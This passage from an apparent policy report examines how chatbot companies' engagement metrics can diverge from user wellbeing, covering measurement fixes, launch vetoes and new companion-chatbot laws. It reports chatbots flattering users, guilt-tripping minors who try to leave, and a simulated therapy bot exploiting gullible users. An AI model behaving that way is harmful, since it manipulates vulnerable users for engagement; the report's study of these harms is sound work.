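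A company can watch for this with a second measure that it doesn't use in training or launch decisions. For example, clinicians could read a fresh random sample of conversations every few months. If W keeps improving while the clinicians see no improvement, W has probably stopped tracking V.

### Asking users what they want

A company can also keep using user feedback but ask users a different question, or ask it later. The best evidence on asking a different question comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted to see. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

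The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations (a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small).

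| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement than when they were shown the latest tweets. A company that selected by time spent would therefore choose engagement ranking, even though its users would say that the tweets they saw were hardly better overall and that the political ones were worse.

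Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. Like the correction in the previous example, this small change adds a direct measure of something that user approval leaves out.

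The study only simulated the alternative feed, so it can't show how the feed would affect retention or users over several months. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The difference between the results for all tweets and those for political tweets is probably the most useful finding for chatbots. An average over all subjects can hide a problem in one subject, and coding questions could easily dominate a chatbot's average. A company could ask users whether they want more answers like the one they just received, and report the results for relationships and health separately.

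The finding about hostility suggests that measuring stated preferences will not remove flattery on its own. People who want to hear that their opponents are wrong may also want to be told they are right. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, researchers asked participants directly about the quality of the answers, and participants rated the flattering ones higher.

Asking users later helps when events reveal the mistake. In the invented comparison of two chatbots that draft difficult messages, 20% of one version's users and 5% of the other's came to regret the message. If a company surveyed 100 users of each version two weeks later, it would expect 20 users of the first and 5 of the second to report regret. That difference is three standard errors by the rough method used earlier, so a small survey could be enough. But the company would have to wait two weeks and persuade regretful users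 to answer. Like later ratings, the survey would miss false beliefs that users still held.

### Guardrail metrics and comparison groups

A company can track harm with a guardrail metric, a separate measure that must not worsen if a change is to launch, instead of combining harm with other outcomes in one score. This prevents a large gain in retention from offsetting a rise in harm. It works only if the guardrail can detect the harm.

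For rare harms, a company needs either a much larger test than the earlier A/B test, which had 100,000 users per group, or a guardrail based on something more common, such as unearned praise. A common-sense rule would block a launch when harm rises by a statistically clear amount. Under this rule, a test of that size would fail to detect a one-fifth rise in signs of psychosis or mania about four times in five, and the harmful version would be allowed to launch. A stricter rule would make the team show that harm has not risen by more than a set amount. But even if both groups had 70 cases, two standard errors of the difference would be about 24 cases, so the test could not rule out an increase of a third.

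Small increases can also add up across launches. Suppose a company makes twenty changes in a year, and each raises the rate of a harm by 1%. By the end of the year the rate is 22% higher. No single test would show this, but the company could keep a random group of users on the January version and compare them with users who got every change.

| With one million users in each group | Cases in old version | Cases in new version | Difference in standard errors |
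|---|---|---|---|
| After one launch | 700 | 707 | 0.2 |
| After twenty launches | 700 | 854 | 3.9 |

Platforms can run such comparisons for years, as Facebook did with the group of users, described at the start, who had fewer quality filters. But Facebook was comparing activity, and a similar comparison of chatbot users would reveal harm only if the company also counted signs of harm.

A chatbot company would have to pay to keep an old model running, and it would be wrong to withhold a fix for a dangerous fault from a million people. The company could reduce both problems by giving everyone the current model and safety fixes, and withholding only features likely to raise V, such as notifications or prompts to continue an old conversation.

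A company can also test whole conversations. A tester, or a model playing a user, talks to the chatbot for many turns, and graders judge the exchange as a whole. This could detect safeguards that weaken during long chats, but the company needs its usage data to know how many people have such chats. In the invented example of the first section, weighting the tested rate of harm for each kind of chat by that kind's share of all chats would have revealed the doubling before the harms occurred. This estimate depends on simulated users behaving like the people who have long chats.

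### What developers say they measure

Three months after withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". OpenAI adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and that the company is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

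In the same statement, OpenAI says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It argues that its interests match its users' because people it helps will stay subscribed. Many users do return and subscribe because ChatGPT helps them, but those who are unhealthily dependent on it also return and renew.

The statement includes no figures and no measure of whether users did what they came for. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI decides that a visit succeeded, and whether it has ever rejected a version that raised the return rate but lowered that measure of success. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5%, a number that teams could easily track.

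Other parts of the statement are more concrete, such as the break reminders, which users can see. OpenAI also worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for multi-turn conversations. These guides address the gap left by single-answer tests, although OpenAI applies them to its own model.

Anthropic has disclosed a study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, including its method and error checks. Outsiders can therefore criticise it in detail, which they can't do with a statement of goals. But they can't repeat it on the same conversations, which are private, and it doesn't show which metrics Anthropic uses to decide on launches.

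### Someone else's power to refuse

Measuring harm changes nothing if the people who decide on a launch can ignore the results. A team has a reason to ignore them when the company judges its success by a product metric. OpenAI's Model Behavior team and X's safety teams reportedly saw problems coming but lacked the authority to stop a launch.

How much a veto helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy and the share of winning candidates that are harmful. In the earlier arithmetic, about 30% of winners lowered true value in the young product and about 70% did in the mature one. Suppose an independent reviewer correctly judges four out of five harmful candidates and four out of five beneficial ones.

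| Of 100 winning candidates | Young product | Mature product |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidates blocked | 24 | 56 |
| Harmful candidates launched | 6 | 14 |
| Beneficial candidates blocked | 14 | 6 |
| Beneficial candidates launched | 56 | 24 |
| Harmful share of launches | 10% | 37% |

The reviewer greatly reduces the harmful share in both products. But in the young product, the veto also stops 14 useful changes, more than twice as many as in the mature one. A company could limit this loss by requiring review only for changes likely to affect V, such as changes to tone, memory or notifications, and letting engineers fix bugs without review.

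The reviewer also has to be independent in practice. Someone whose bonus depends on daily active users has nearly the same incentives as the metric's owner. The medical directors at UnitedHealth had formal authority to decide coverage, but the lawsuit over nH Predict is partly about whether they exercised it. Reviewers can also fall behind, as they did at the software company that doubled its output.

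OpenAI has promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, which is a step in this direction. The cases show what can happen when nobody uses a veto, but no published work compares launches with and without an independent reviewer, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Laws on warnings and laws on engagement

The first US state laws on companion chatbots mainly require warnings and crisis protocols. Newer laws restrict how a chatbot holds a user's attention, and China's rules also address the provider's goals.

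| Law or inquiry | Warnings and crisis protocols | Engagement design and metrics |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (2025) | Notice that the user is not talking to a human; protocol for suicidal users | None |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Similar notice and protocol; break reminders for minors | None |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Crisis protocol and usage reminders for children | Default time limits and no push notifications for children; risk assessment before release |
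| New York, Article 48 (2026) | Ban on replies to minors that endorse self-harm | Ban on flattering minors and on engagement that overrides safeguards |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | Notice and protocol; break reminders for minors | For minors, ban on rewards meant to maximise time and on guilt when they leave |
| China, Interim Measures (2026) | AI notice, intervention in a crisis, reminder every two hours | Ban on addiction as a service goal; safety assessment must cover usage time |
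| Federal Trade Commission inquiry (2025) | None | Demand for data on usage, growth plans and launch decisions |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for longer could comply with every provision. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have required companies to undergo regular third-party audits and to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The engagement clause was still in the bill in July 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading SB 243*, 2025), but the final law contains neither that clause nor the audit requirement. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, though that doesn't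 establish why legislators removed the clause.

New York's first law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has the same gap. It defines an AI companion partly by its use of stored information to "facilitate ongoing engagement", but sets no limit on that engagement.

Both states have since passed stricter laws for minors. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires children's accounts, by default, to stop after one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and to keep push notifications and most long-term memory off. Only a parent can change these settings, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). The limits cap the time a company can gain from each child. Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Boston 25 News'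 *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* adds that the legislation requires an independent audit, which would let someone outside the company check its claims.

New York's Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that it applies to many general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. The ban on flattery targets V directly. The clause on engagement is narrower because it covers only engagement that overrides the system's safeguards. If a company lengthened a teenager's conversations with every safeguard intact, only the other bans would apply. According to The Indian Express's *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026), the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so courts may have to decide when encouragement becomes illegal.

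Oregon's law comes closest to addressing the behaviour in the study of how companion apps respond to a goodbye. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages that simulate loneliness or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation. It also covers rewards meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion. An internal document that sets a target for minutes per user could help prove that purpose. Washington's law bans a wider range of techniques, including excessive praise and discouraging breaks. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that such terms are subjective and could cover harmless features, such as a reminder to continue a conversation. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

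China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They protect adults as well as minors. According to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to induce addiction or replace social contact. Article 8 bars them from catering to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage users' real relationships. Article 19 requires a service to stop when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation.

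Article 10 may be hard to enforce on its own, because a company can easily leave "addiction" out of its written goals while still rewarding teams for the time users spend. The safety assessments make it somewhat stronger. According to City-Yuwa, they must cover user numbers, usage time and age, among other subjects. A provider must submit an assessment to the provincial authorities when it launches a service or adds related functions, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Regulators therefore see some of the numbers that would reveal heavy use, though the public may not.

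The fines are low. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would matter far more to a large company.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked the most detailed questions about metrics. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires monthly counts of daily active users and the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes spent per day, broken down by age group. The 95th percentile would show a change among heavy users that an average can hide, as Chai's average did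 when the company left out its longest conversations.

The FTC also asked for the companies' plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. For each version, the companies must report which harms they assessed before launch, which metrics and thresholds they used, which protective measures they rejected and why, and the job titles of the people who approved the launch. These answers would settle several questions left open by the cases of ChatGPT, Grok and Character.AI. But the inquiry is a study, so it imposes no rules on design, and the FTC can publish confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form.

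### Cost, paternalism and lost benefit

Companies object that such duties are expensive. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that China's draft rules could bring significant new compliance burdens. In the United States, a company must also comply with state laws that differ on details such as how often a chatbot must remind minors that it is not human. Large companies can spread these costs over more users, so the rules may favour them over small competitors.

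Some remedies cost much more than others, however. Grading a thousand replies for flattery is cheap for any company that can already run A/B tests, while keeping an old model for a year may not be. Lawmakers can also reserve the heavier duties for large services, as China partly does with its user thresholds. The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because someone or something has to read intimate conversations to find signs of dependence. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio limit what employees see, but users still have to trust the company with the text.

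A second objection is that adults should decide for themselves how to use an AI companion. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft rules with the first laws in New York and California. It describes the American approach as letting users choose the form of an artificial relationship and intervening only for extreme dangers such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and asks providers to build social values into the product.

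The objection is strongest against rules that require officials to judge which relationships are good for people, such as China's ban on excessive catering. It is much weaker against an easy exit, which helps adults do what they have already decided to do. Changing a metric doesn't forbid users from doing anything either. A company that selects for time spent is already shaping its chatbot toward a goal users didn't choose. It could stop selecting for flattery and still let adults pick a warm personality.

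The most serious objection is that people will lose something useful. After New York passed Article 48, the industry group Tech:NYC argued that protecting children should not cut them off from tools that help them learn (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). A lonely teenager might also lose a source of comfort.

Article 48 stops a chatbot from using what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. This removes the kind of notes that let the simulated therapy chatbot single out gullible users. But a chatbot may also need such details to give vulnerable people suitable advice. If it can't use what a teenager said about their eating disorder, it may recommend a strict diet the next day.

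A company could measure this trade-off by randomly assigning adult volunteers to a chatbot with or without memory, then comparing the help they got and the signs of harm. The results might not apply to minors, but they would show whether a safeguard makes the chatbot much less helpful. In the corrected example, selecting against V did not reduce the benefit to users as long as the graders could tell help from flattery.
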